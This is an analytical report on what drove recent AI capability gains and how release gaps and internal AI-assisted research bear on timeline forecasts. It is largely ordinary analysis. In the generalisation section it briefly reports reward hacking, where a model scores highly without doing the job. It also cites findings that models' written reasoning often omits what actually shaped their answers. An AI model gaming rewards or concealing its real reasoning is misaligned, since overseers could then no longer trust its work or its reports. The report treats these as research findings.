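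The objection about Anthropic is harder to assess. Naam notes that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's, and says the company made METR redact the most compelling evidence from a November report on how much its models speed up its research. A lead for Anthropic could explain part of the ratios in the bottom row of the table, but not those in the top row, where the benchmark estimates and the internal results are for the same models.

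The slow growth from June to October may also reflect a change in the work. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks. If employees respond to a better model by giving it harder two-hour jobs, the success rate on two-hour jobs can stay the same while the model improves. METR's fixed set of tasks avoids this problem, but it leaves out much of what makes the employees' jobs hard.

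## What kind of scaling produced the gains

Models have improved on almost every test covered so far. Over the same period, developers pretrained larger models, did more reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, let models reason for longer, and gave them tools. The table shows how much scores on each test have changed and what probably caused the change.

| Test | Early result | Latest result | What changed in between | What still fails |
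|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic with irrelevant remarks | GPT-4o lost 32 points | Three models lost at most 2 points | Mainly the choice of remarks, since GPT-4o took both tests | Competition problems in distorted form |
| Blocksworld with misleading names | Claude 3 Opus, 0% | Gemini 3 Flash, 97% | Reasoning training and longer reasoning | Impossible goals, shortest plans |
| Tower of Hanoi, every move written out | Collapse at about 8 disks | No published rerun | – | Unknown |
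| ARC-AGI | GPT-4o, 5% (version 1) | GPT-6.2 Astra, 100% (version 3) | Reasoning training, longer reasoning, memory between moves | Some games when the model keeps only its own notes |
| SimpleBench | GPT-4o, 17.8% | Claude Fable 5.1, 86.6% | Reasoning training, plus changes that companies keep secret | Some trick questions |
| Humanity's First Exam, picture questions | GPT-6 Astra, 73.9% | GPT-6.2 Astra, 90.2% | Not published | The same few pictures every time |
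| AA-Omniscience | GPT-5, 39% right | Claude Fable 5.2, 79% right (revised test) | Probably more stored knowledge | Guessing when the answer is missing |
| Princeton's agent reliability score | Weakest agent, 0.69 | Best agent, 0.87 | Newer models in the same software | Reworded instructions, unnoticed failures |
| METR's time horizon at 50% | GPT-5, 2 hours 17 minutes | GPT-6 Astra, about a working week | Probably reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Work that needs judgment |

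The fourth column is partly guesswork. Companies rarely change one thing at a time, and they publish little about what they changed.

### A larger model without reasoning training

The nearest thing to a public experiment on larger pretraining is GPT-4.5, from February 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) calls it the company's largest chat model yet and explains that it does not think before it responds. These are its scores, in per cent, beside those of GPT-4o and the small reasoning model o3-mini:

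| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| Software fixes (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |
| Freelance software jobs (SWE-Lancer Diamond) | 23.3 | 32.6 | 10.8 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o in every row, so larger pretraining still helped. But in competition mathematics, o3-mini, a small model with reasoning training, scored more than twice as high as the much larger GPT-4.5, which lacked that training. GPT-4.5 did better than o3-mini on factual questions, which require stored knowledge. o3-mini also did worse than both conventional models on freelance software jobs (the last row), so the results don't divide neatly into reasoning tasks that favor reasoning training and knowledge tasks that favor larger pretraining.

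OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had warned that GPT-4.5 "won't crush benchmarks", according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025). In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as a disaster.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of scale, because OpenAI also changed the model's architecture and its further training, part of which used data from smaller models. OpenAI did not publish the model's size or the computing power used to train it. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, so the high estimate of total chip-days is 4.6 times the low one.

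GPT-4.5 also can't show how much pretraining contributes to a model that is later trained to reason. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* points to evidence from open models that reinforcement learning works much better after more pretraining. If each kind of training makes the other more effective, neither accounts for a fixed share of the gains.

### One model before and after reasoning training

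Reasoning training can help a model give better answers with the same number of tokens, or teach it to make good use of many more. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord separates these effects by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the conventional model it was probably derived from. With the same number of tokens, the reasoning model was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from reasoning about 30 times as long.

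Ord then compares the returns from further scaling, using charts that OpenAI published for AIME. Using 100 times as much computation to answer raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. In the middle of the scale, his figures amount roughly to

gain in percentage points = 30 × log₁₀(I) + 15 × log₁₀(R)

where I is the factor by which test-time compute grows and R the factor for reinforcement learning. Ten times as much reinforcement learning adds 15 points, which a model could also gain by reasoning about three times as long.

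Scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap at first because developers had done so little of it. In Ord's illustration, the tenfold increase from o1 to o3 added only about 9% to the total cost of training. Once reinforcement learning uses as much computation as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Longer reasoning also raises the cost of every use of the model. Ord predicted in November 2025 that the cheap gains would end after another jump or two. Models have improved greatly since then, but outsiders can't tell whether companies paid these rising costs or found more efficient methods. His estimates rest mostly on one kind of test and on charts from which OpenAI had removed most of the figures for computing power.

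Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning training reduces the pretraining needed for a given level of performance about tenfold. In its example, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of reasoning training match the results that once took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. This would explain how GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 although it probably used less computation in training. Epoch AI warns that the factor is rough and varies between tests, and the estimate leaves out the cost of generating longer answers.

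A different approach is to test models without letting them write out their reasoning, which is called chain of thought (CoT). In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models this way, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks. GPT-5.5 had a 50% chance of answering questions that take people about three minutes. This time horizon has doubled about every 373 days, while METR earlier estimated a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks with written reasoning. Ward and colleagues conclude that most gains since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning.

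The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is less rigorous than it appears. The two trends use different tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for the slower one runs from 167 to 691 days, which includes 182 days. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated many of the human times. Forbidding a reasoning model to reason may also lower its performance for reasons unrelated to its underlying ability.

*The Illusion of Thinking* compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on puzzles, giving both the same token budget. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but not on small, easy ones or large, hard ones. Reasoning training therefore did more on medium-sized puzzles than let models write at greater length.

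Even these rough methods fail for the newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together, without saying how much each contributed. Epoch AI had expected GPT-6 to use more training computation than GPT-4.5, but it also says that training computation is hard to define. For example, if a large model writes the training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the computation used to train the larger one.

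The benchmark results only hint at what kind of scaling produced the gains. Lee breaks down the Epoch Capabilities Index by field in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Pretraining on more text would probably raise scores in both fields, so the unevenness may reflect what each company chose to train for. Fable 5.2 scored 32 points higher than Fable 5.1 on the picture questions of Humanity's First Exam while writing less reasoning on average, so longer reasoning can't explain that gain.

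### Tools and the software around a model

Some gains required no change to the model. Changing two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, and adding a classical planner raised GPT-5.4's score on disguised Blocksworld from 33% to 100%.

A number maze in Math Misery?'s *Can your AI solve this HexSum (5, 20) Maze puzzle?* (2026) shows why tools help. The solver must divide a honeycomb of 90 numbered cells into 30 connected chains that each add up to 20, so that the chains form one continuous path through every cell. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a C program and returned a valid solution. ChatGPT stopped without solving the puzzle, possibly because it ran out of time. This is only one blogger's trial, but it suggests that tools help because the model has to describe the search correctly, and the computer can then try the possibilities and keep track of them.

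A model's own ability still matters when it has tools. With the same Python interpreter, o4-mini corrected its strategy for the River Crossing puzzle, but GPT-4o did not. Part of the apparent gain from tools therefore comes from the training that taught the model to use them.

### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

More test-time compute usually helps, but Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which it lowers accuracy. A typical prompt contains a statement that you have an apple and an orange, up to five distracting statements about probabilities, and a question about how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 answered correctly almost every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% of the time when prompted to reason at length. In its longer reasoning, it returned to the distracting numbers and tried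 to use them.

In a second experiment, Gema and colleagues set no reasoning length. They collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1 was right in about 70% of its shortest answers and 30% of its longest. This drop is larger, but it is weaker evidence that longer reasoning causes errors, because a model may write more when it is already failing to solve the problem. On logic puzzles with many linked clues, most models did worse in their longest answers, yet several did better when prompted to reason more. Difficulty with the puzzles therefore seems to have caused at least some of the extra length. Opus 4's drop is harder to explain this way, since the researchers set the amount of reasoning.

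The effect also depended on the model and the distraction. When o3 was asked to reason more, its performance stayed stable on the fruit question and improved when the distractions were Python code. Longer reasoning did no harm on ordinary arithmetic tests.

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) interrupted a model's reasoning after every step and forced it to answer immediately. On MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, the open model R1-VL scored 26.2% with no reasoning and 52.8% when allowed to finish its reasoning. It would have scored 68.5% if it had stopped reasoning on each problem as soon as its forced answer was correct.

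No real system could stop there, because it would have to know the right answer. The figure is also inflated because the model gets a new chance to be right after every step. A model that guessed at random among four options at each of ten steps would be right at least once 94% of the time. Caldarella and colleagues respond that models lost correct answers more often on free-form questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), the reverse of what guessing would produce. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show how much of the 15.7-point gap comes from guessing. Simple rules for stopping early cut up to half of the redundant reasoning but did not prevent models from losing correct answers.

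*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) also found diminishing returns and cases where models abandoned correct answers. The best reasoning length varied with the difficulty of the question, so a developer can't solve the problem with one fixed limit. The newest models may still have this problem. Gemini 4 Neon scored 4.5 points lower on the picture questions of Humanity's First Exam at its highest reasoning setting than at its low one, although chance could explain a difference of that size.

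### Do the written steps cause the answer?

Even if longer reasoning produced most of the gains, the evidence is mixed on whether models reach their answers through the steps they write. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2025 study of leading open models in which 30% to 60% of the steps had "minimal causal impact" on answers to mathematics questions. Removing half of them barely lowered accuracy. When Kambhampati's laboratory replaced the correct reasoning in a model's training examples with incorrect or irrelevant reasoning, the model did no worse on a formal task. In a 2024 experiment at New York University, rows of dots could replace written steps.

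Other experiments show that the content of the reasoning can matter a great deal. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) inserted faults into partly written solutions and had 13 models finish them. A mathematical error reduced the smallest models' accuracy by 50–60%, so those models were clearly relying on the content. Unnecessary steps reduced it by at most 6%. Larger models lost much less accuracy from the mathematical errors.

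Large models may resist a faulty step because they don't use it, or because they detect and correct it. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that reasoning models mostly recovered from edits to their reasoning, but the edits affected how efficiently they reasoned. This fits correction better, because text that a model doesn't use should have no effect. Changes of style also affected the models, which is hard to explain if only the logic matters.

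These findings conflict less than they seem to. If a solution checks the same sum twice, deleting one check does no harm, but the answer still depends on the sum. The studies of deleted steps show that much of the text is redundant, not that a model could do without all of it. Ward and colleagues' three-minute horizon suggests that it could not.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports that models' written reasoning often leaves out things that influenced their answers. So even when the written steps contain no errors, the model may have reached its answer another way. Outsiders can't repeat these experiments on the leading closed models because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic hide the raw reasoning.

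### A small model that learned to imitate

Nobody outside the companies that build leading models knows exactly what those models were trained on, so it is hard to tell whether a model failed on a problem similar to its training data or very different from it. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) avoids this problem by training a small language model from scratch on only the 15 puzzle. In this puzzle, the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid with one empty square until the tiles are in order.

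1. Bhatia invented a language of 17 tokens: one for each tile, one for the empty square, and a full stop.
2. Each sentence starts with 16 tokens that describe the scrambled board. The tiles that move follow in order, and the full stop marks the solution.
3. A conventional program solved a million random boards, which gave a million sentences.
4. The model learned to predict the next token in these sentences, as an LLM does with ordinary text. Predicting the next token now meant choosing the next move.
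5. Bhatia tested it on 3,000 new boards, and it solved 2,998. In 2,996 cases, it made exactly the moves that the program would have made.

Memorization can't explain this success, because the puzzle has over ten trillion possible boards. But the model failed on a board that was one move from the solution. If only tile 15 and the empty square have changed places, for example, the whole solution is `15 .`, one move and a full stop. The model also failed on a solved board, where it only had to write the full stop. Instead of finishing, it made several moves and then tried to move a tile that couldn't move. It had given its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

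The cause is the training boards. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million training boards probably included none. The model had still trained on the final move a million times, since every solution passes through a board that is one move from the end. But those boards always appeared after a long series of moves, never at the start of a sentence. The model learned enough to solve almost any random board, but not the general rule that a person would learn.

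This shows how a model trained by imitation can become highly skilled and still fail on problems people expect to be easy. It doesn't prove that large models' errors have the same cause, because Bhatia's model had no reinforcement learning, couldn't write out any reasoning and was trained on only one puzzle. Adding easy boards to its training data would probably fix this weakness, and developers could fix many weaknesses in larger models the same way, without changing how those models learn.

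### How far models generalise

Critics believe that leading models have the same limitation on a much larger scale. Marcus has long argued that neural networks fail outside the range of their training data. Kruer argues in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes* that companies can now teach a model almost any specific task with a clear measure of success, but that the model generalises well only to very similar tasks. Small changes then lead to failure or to reward hacking, where the model gets a high score without doing the job.

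Models have, however, proved things no one had proved before, and a model can't copy the proof of an open problem from its training data. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry. Kruer himself was writing after an AI result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

Kruer answers that pure mathematics is the best possible case for AI. A theorem's statement specifies exactly what counts as success, and mathematicians have often examined it for decades. Attempts can be written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. These checks supply the scores for reinforcement learning during training, and afterward they let people discard every failure. If a model has a one in a thousand chance of finding a proof on each attempt, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one in 5,000 independent attempts. Such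 a proof would demonstrate what the model can do, but the model's pass^k would be practically zero.

Most work has no such checker, and writing one can take more effort than doing the work. Kruer's example is processor design, where a project typically has about three engineers working on specification and testing for every one working on design. Even Lean has had bugs that made it accept false proofs from language models.

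The argument from checking doesn't fully explain the unit distance proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the model worked without Lean, by reasoning "like a human would". The model may have learned that skill from checkable problems, but no checker guided the proof. Bubeck also attributes the Apple puzzle results to a quirk of training that he says models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have. He thinks repeating the tests would be interesting, and a published repeat would be better evidence than his assurance.

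Kambhampati proposes that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", something between matching patterns and reasoning. On this account, the written steps make a useful continuation more likely, much as mumbling related words can jog someone's memory, but they don't describe any reasoning. This would explain why irrelevant steps can work and why progress has been fastest in mathematics and code. However, retrieval loose enough to assemble a new proof is hard to tell apart from reasoning.

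Much of the dispute depends on what counts as "near" the training data. If critics decide this only after seeing whether a model succeeds, no result could prove them wrong. To make their claim testable, they would have to define "near" in advance and name tasks that the next generation of models will still fail. Later models did well on several earlier candidates, including disguised Blocksworld and the first ARC-AGI puzzles. Kruer's claim about small changes is also too strong for easy tasks, since leading models now handle reworded school arithmetic well.

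Showing that models generalise broadly would require reliable success on work that no program scored during training. Even deep proofs don't meet this requirement. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer because its hidden games differ from the public ones, but companies may have trained on games of their own. When Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, none met the standard for an employee. If press reports are right, models improved within a year at METR's task of designing an evaluation, which is evidence for broad generalisation.

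A company could test this directly by training two copies of one model, giving only one of them extra reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, and having people judge both on a different kind of work. If the extra training improved that work too, the result would be strong evidence of broad generalisation, but if it improved only mathematics and code, Kruer's view would be much more plausible.

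## Whether slower releases would change AI timelines

Forecasts of more powerful AI systems depend on how much capability rises per year, and a longer wait followed by a bigger improvement can leave that rate unchanged. Companies also finish models that they don't sell, so public releases can lag behind what they have. A later-than-expected release from a leading company therefore does not by itself show that progress has slowed or that forecasts should move to later dates, though people often conclude this.

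### How a trend becomes a date

A scaling-based forecast extends a measured trend, such as growth in computing power, until it reaches a threshold. Mantell and Stewart report that the AI computing capacity companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest training runs grew at this rate, an ability that needed 1,000 times as much computation as today's largest run would arrive in about 7.5 years. Better algorithms shorten the wait because they get the same result from less computation. If algorithmic efficiency also improved 2.5-fold a year, effective compute, which is computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, would grow 6.25-fold a year and the wait would fall to 3.8 years.

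Other forecasts extend a trend in measured capability, such as scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier models. Extending the recent trend to 1 January 2027 gives a score of 170, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176. That interval spans almost nine months of progress at the recent rate.

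The threshold is harder to choose than the trend, since nobody knows what ECI score a model would need to automate a researcher's job. Time horizons are easier to interpret. If a horizon doubles every d days, the time it takes to grow from H₀ to H is

T = d × log₂(H/H₀)

Ryan Greenblatt used this method in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He expected a doubling time of about 170 days and thought that AI research might speed up substantially once models completed month-long tasks 80% of the time. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, and a working month is about 167 hours, or 400 times as long. An increase of that size takes 8.6 doublings, which at about 170 days each puts the threshold four years after August 2025.

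### The argument from slow releases

The argument has four steps:

1. Companies release a model soon after it becomes clearly better than the last one, so release dates show when capability rose.
2. The gaps between major releases have grown.
3. Progress has therefore slowed.
4. Forecasts that assumed the earlier pace should move to later dates.

The last step follows from the third, but the third follows from the first two only if each release brings the same improvement. The yearly gain is the gain per release multiplied by the number of releases per year, so four releases that each add 3.5 ECI points give the same 14 points a year as two that each add 7.

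Slower releases would still have a small effect on when the public sees a new ability. If capability inside a company rises steadily, customers get a new ability on average half a release gap after the company develops it. That delay is six weeks with four releases a year and three months with two. If a forecaster doubled the expected wait for a distant threshold because releases had become half as frequent, the correction would be much larger than those six extra weeks.

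Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) guards against the opposite mistake of treating more frequent releases as faster progress. One of its methods estimates a score for each day by drawing a straight line between successive record-setting models, so extra releases along the same line don't change the scores. Three of its four measures of capability still showed clear acceleration when reasoning models arrived. The fourth, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no clear acceleration. The three that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers, so the finding may not extend to other work.

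### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, almost 29 months apart. The second premise was already doubtful, because the wait between GPT-3 and GPT-4 had been longer, at about 33 months. Even so, many people had expected a leap like the earlier ones. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford called the new model a small step for intelligence, though a giant leap for ordinary people. He also noted that o1 and o3 had already impressed people between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

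The ECI supports his reading. GPT-5 scored 23.8 points more than GPT-4 but only 2.5 more than o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. So about nine tenths of the improvement had already reached the public in models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The table counts every model, from any company, that set a new record. All scores are Epoch AI's from September 2026.

| Period | New records | Average gap | Average gain per record | Gain per year |
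|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (March 2023 to June 2024) | 4 | 116 days | 1.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 (June 2024 to August 2025) | 6 | 69 days | 3.3 points | 17.7 points |
| GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (August 2025 to June 2026) | 7 | 44 days | 1.8 points | 14.9 points |

Progress during the wait for GPT-5 was thus slow at first, then very fast. For almost a year after GPT-4, no model beat it, and Claude 3 Opus then did so by only 0.3 points. GPT-4's score is uncertain by about five points, but even if the true score were at the low end of that range, the gain up to June 2024 would be only about 7 points a year. A forecaster who extended that pace would have badly underestimated progress over the following year.

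After GPT-5, records came over 50% more often, yet the yearly gain fell slightly. The fall probably doesn't mean that the underlying trend slowed, because part of the earlier yearly gain came from a one-off jump with the first reasoning models. But it shows that the frequency of releases, whether higher or lower, is poor evidence of the speed of progress.

All these scores have to come from the same date because Epoch AI recalculates the index as it adds results. Gemini 3 Pro had 153.99 points in an earlier set of scores and 153.06 by September 2026. The difference equals more than three weeks of progress at the recent rate, enough to distort a comparison between two releases a month or two apart.

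### Why Greenblatt moved his forecast

Greenblatt lengthened his timelines after GPT-5. At the start of 2025, he gave a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029, and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. In August, he lowered these to 15% and 45%.

He moved his forecast back in 2025 because progress was less dramatic than he had considered possible. The 29-month gap had little to do with his decision. He had thought that much more reinforcement learning and larger training runs might produce a 50% time horizon of eight hours by then, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. Even so, horizons were growing faster than before, doubling about every 135 days in 2025 compared with 185 days in 2024.

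A reader objected that GPT-5 might be weak evidence of what OpenAI could build, since the company may have wanted a cheap model that matched its competitors. This is plausible, as GPT-5 probably used less training computation than GPT-4.5. Greenblatt replied on Redwood Research's blog that most of his update came from 2025 as a whole, and that GPT-5 only prompted him to write it up. That is a better basis for a revision than a single release, but the forecast was still too slow in the short run.

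His 170-day doubling time implied a horizon of about five or six hours by February 2026, depending on which of METR's GPT-5 estimates he started from. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval extending down to 5.3 hours. By November, his trend implied 16 to 20 hours, while press reports put the leading models at about a working week. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks, but both results exceeded his projections.

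### Four Google models in seven weeks

Google's releases in 2026 included both a long gap and a burst. Mills (2026) reports in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that its chief executive promised a major model for June. People expected Gemini 3.5 Pro, but it never came out, and Axios attributed the delay partly to poor morale at Google DeepMind. Gemini 4 Argon appeared on 30 September, nearly a year after Gemini 3.

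Three more Gemini 4 models followed by 18 November. EconoTimes' *Google introduces three Gemini 4 models in November AI update* (2026) lists them as Hydrogen, Neon and Carbon, which is for complex projects and research. Google promoted Neon as offering leading performance at a lower cost (Kavukcuoglu, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). A company can release models of different sizes and prices from the same round of research, so four models in seven weeks don't necessarily mean four separate gains in capability.

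Even the date of a single release can be ambiguous. Argon was at first available only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Google opened it to everyone two weeks later, on 13 October, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). The measured gap between releases would depend on which date was used.

The long gap before Argon tells us more about Google than about AI. Between February and August, the best ECI score of any Google model rose by only 2.5 points, from Gemini 3.1 Pro's 154.6 to Gemini 3.7 Flash's 157.1, while the best score from any company rose by 6.3. The models Google was selling had evidently fallen behind, but forecasts of when AI will first do something depend on whichever company is ahead.

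A short period without a new record score is also weak evidence of a slowdown. By 1 September, Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 had been the record for 12 weeks and was 2.7 points below the trend line. Ten weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, about six points above the line. The two scores come from different versions of the index, so the exact difference is uncertain, but it is too large to result from a small recalculation.

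### When a longer gap is evidence

A longer gap between releases is evidence of slower progress if its cause also slows research. Scarce chips are the clearest example. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced chips. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to that computing power.

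Moonshot's best ECI score rose from 140.6 with Kimi K2 in July 2025 to 157.3 with Kimi K3 a year later, slightly faster than the record score did. If Moonshot released models half as often and each brought the same gain, its best score would rise half as fast. Fewer chips would probably also make each gain smaller, because researchers would run fewer experiments. Slower releases would matter a great deal for forecasts of Chinese or open-weight models, but less for forecasts of the leading American ones.

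A failed training run is evidence for a similar reason, because the company has used the computing power without getting a better model. But outsiders rarely learn of such failures, and a disappointing release can be easier to interpret. Despite its larger pretraining, GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on the ECI, five points below o1, which had come out two months earlier. This was good evidence that larger pretraining alone was no longer the fastest way to improve models, but not that overall progress had slowed.

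The time between releases is weak evidence of capability when a company withholds a finished model. Mills reports that OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra over security issues. The Chinese trade press article *50天推出4款模型，谷歌想当“造物主”了？* (TMTPost) counts 75 days between OpenAI's previous top model and GPT-6.2 Astra. The cancellation probably lengthened that gap, although OpenAI had been able to train GPT-6.1 Astra.

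Claude Mythos Preview had a larger effect on the public record. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations in spring 2026, and Epoch AI's September data contain no score for it. Among Anthropic's publicly available models, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 on the ECI in February and Opus 4.7 scored 155.9 in April, a rate of only 5 points a year. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 87 hours, compared with 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The 87-hour figure is an extrapolation, but the public scores later jumped as well. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, 6.6 points above Opus 4.7 after less than eight weeks.

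Restricting access to a model doesn't always hide much about its abilities. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*, reports that Anthropic put Fable 5.2 on general sale in November and kept its "unguarded Mythos twin" for vetted groups. If the two differ mainly in their safeguards, the public version's scores on harmless tasks are a good guide to the restricted version's.

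Calls to slow AI down make it more important to know what caused a gap between releases. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). If companies responded by training less, longer gaps would justify moving forecasts to later dates. If they kept training and only delayed releases, their internal models would keep improving and could help build their successors.

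### Faster research inside Anthropic

Seeing such hidden progress requires access to a company's unreleased models. METR had this access for *METR's Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. They took no payment from the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

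METR concluded that Anthropic has probably been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence is that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to the web note *Epoch AI*, this version relies mostly on internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

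The choice of method matters as much as the confidence interval. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR explains the lower figure by suggesting that Anthropic's earlier progress may look slower than it was, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

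In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but that this interpretation no longer fits once unreleased internal models are included. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that do the same in turn.

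METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. Readers can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, to avoid helping other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but that finding also rests partly on redacted evidence.

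Anthropic's public August report had been more cautious, acknowledging a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In *METR's Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (2026)*, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

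### What a twofold speed-up implies

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress would mean AI helps researchers far more than twofold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

Capability, on her account, grows with effective compute, so its growth rate is the sum of two rates, s for better algorithms and c for more training computation. If total growth doubles while c stays the same, algorithms must improve

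(2(s + c) − c)/s = 2 + c/s

times as fast as before. If the two rates were equal at first, that is three times as fast. If algorithms contributed twice as much as computation, it is 2.5 times.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Two to three times as much progress would then take four to nine times as much labour. She raises her estimate to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

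The tenfold figure depends heavily on the inputs. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4 and equal starting rates, algorithms would have to improve 1.8 times as fast, and researchers would need only about three times as much labour. The staff reports are weak support because people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up. But a threefold increase would still be large, and it would probably grow as the models improve. Cotra argues that extrapolating a compounding acceleration would give superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year.

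She considers this timeline much shorter than those of most outside researchers, including the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Mowshowitz places the twofold speed-up several months earlier than that scenario does. Greenblatt had earlier estimated a 10–15% chance that growing acceleration would make horizons double twice as fast as in his trend before models could do month-long tasks. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, put the chance at about 35%.

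### How forecasts have done

Cotra's own forecasts show that progress can quickly outpace a careful guess. In January 2026, she expected the best 50% time horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year and gave an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. By March, she had raised her forecast to more than 100 hours. If the reports of a time horizon of about a working week are right, the January forecast was too low, though the March one may prove too high.

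Forecasts of a slowdown have also not come true so far. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, noted that time horizons were growing tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing power. Reports from November still imply tenfold growth. The prediction could still come true in 2027, and its reasoning resembles Ord's argument that further reinforcement learning will become much more expensive.

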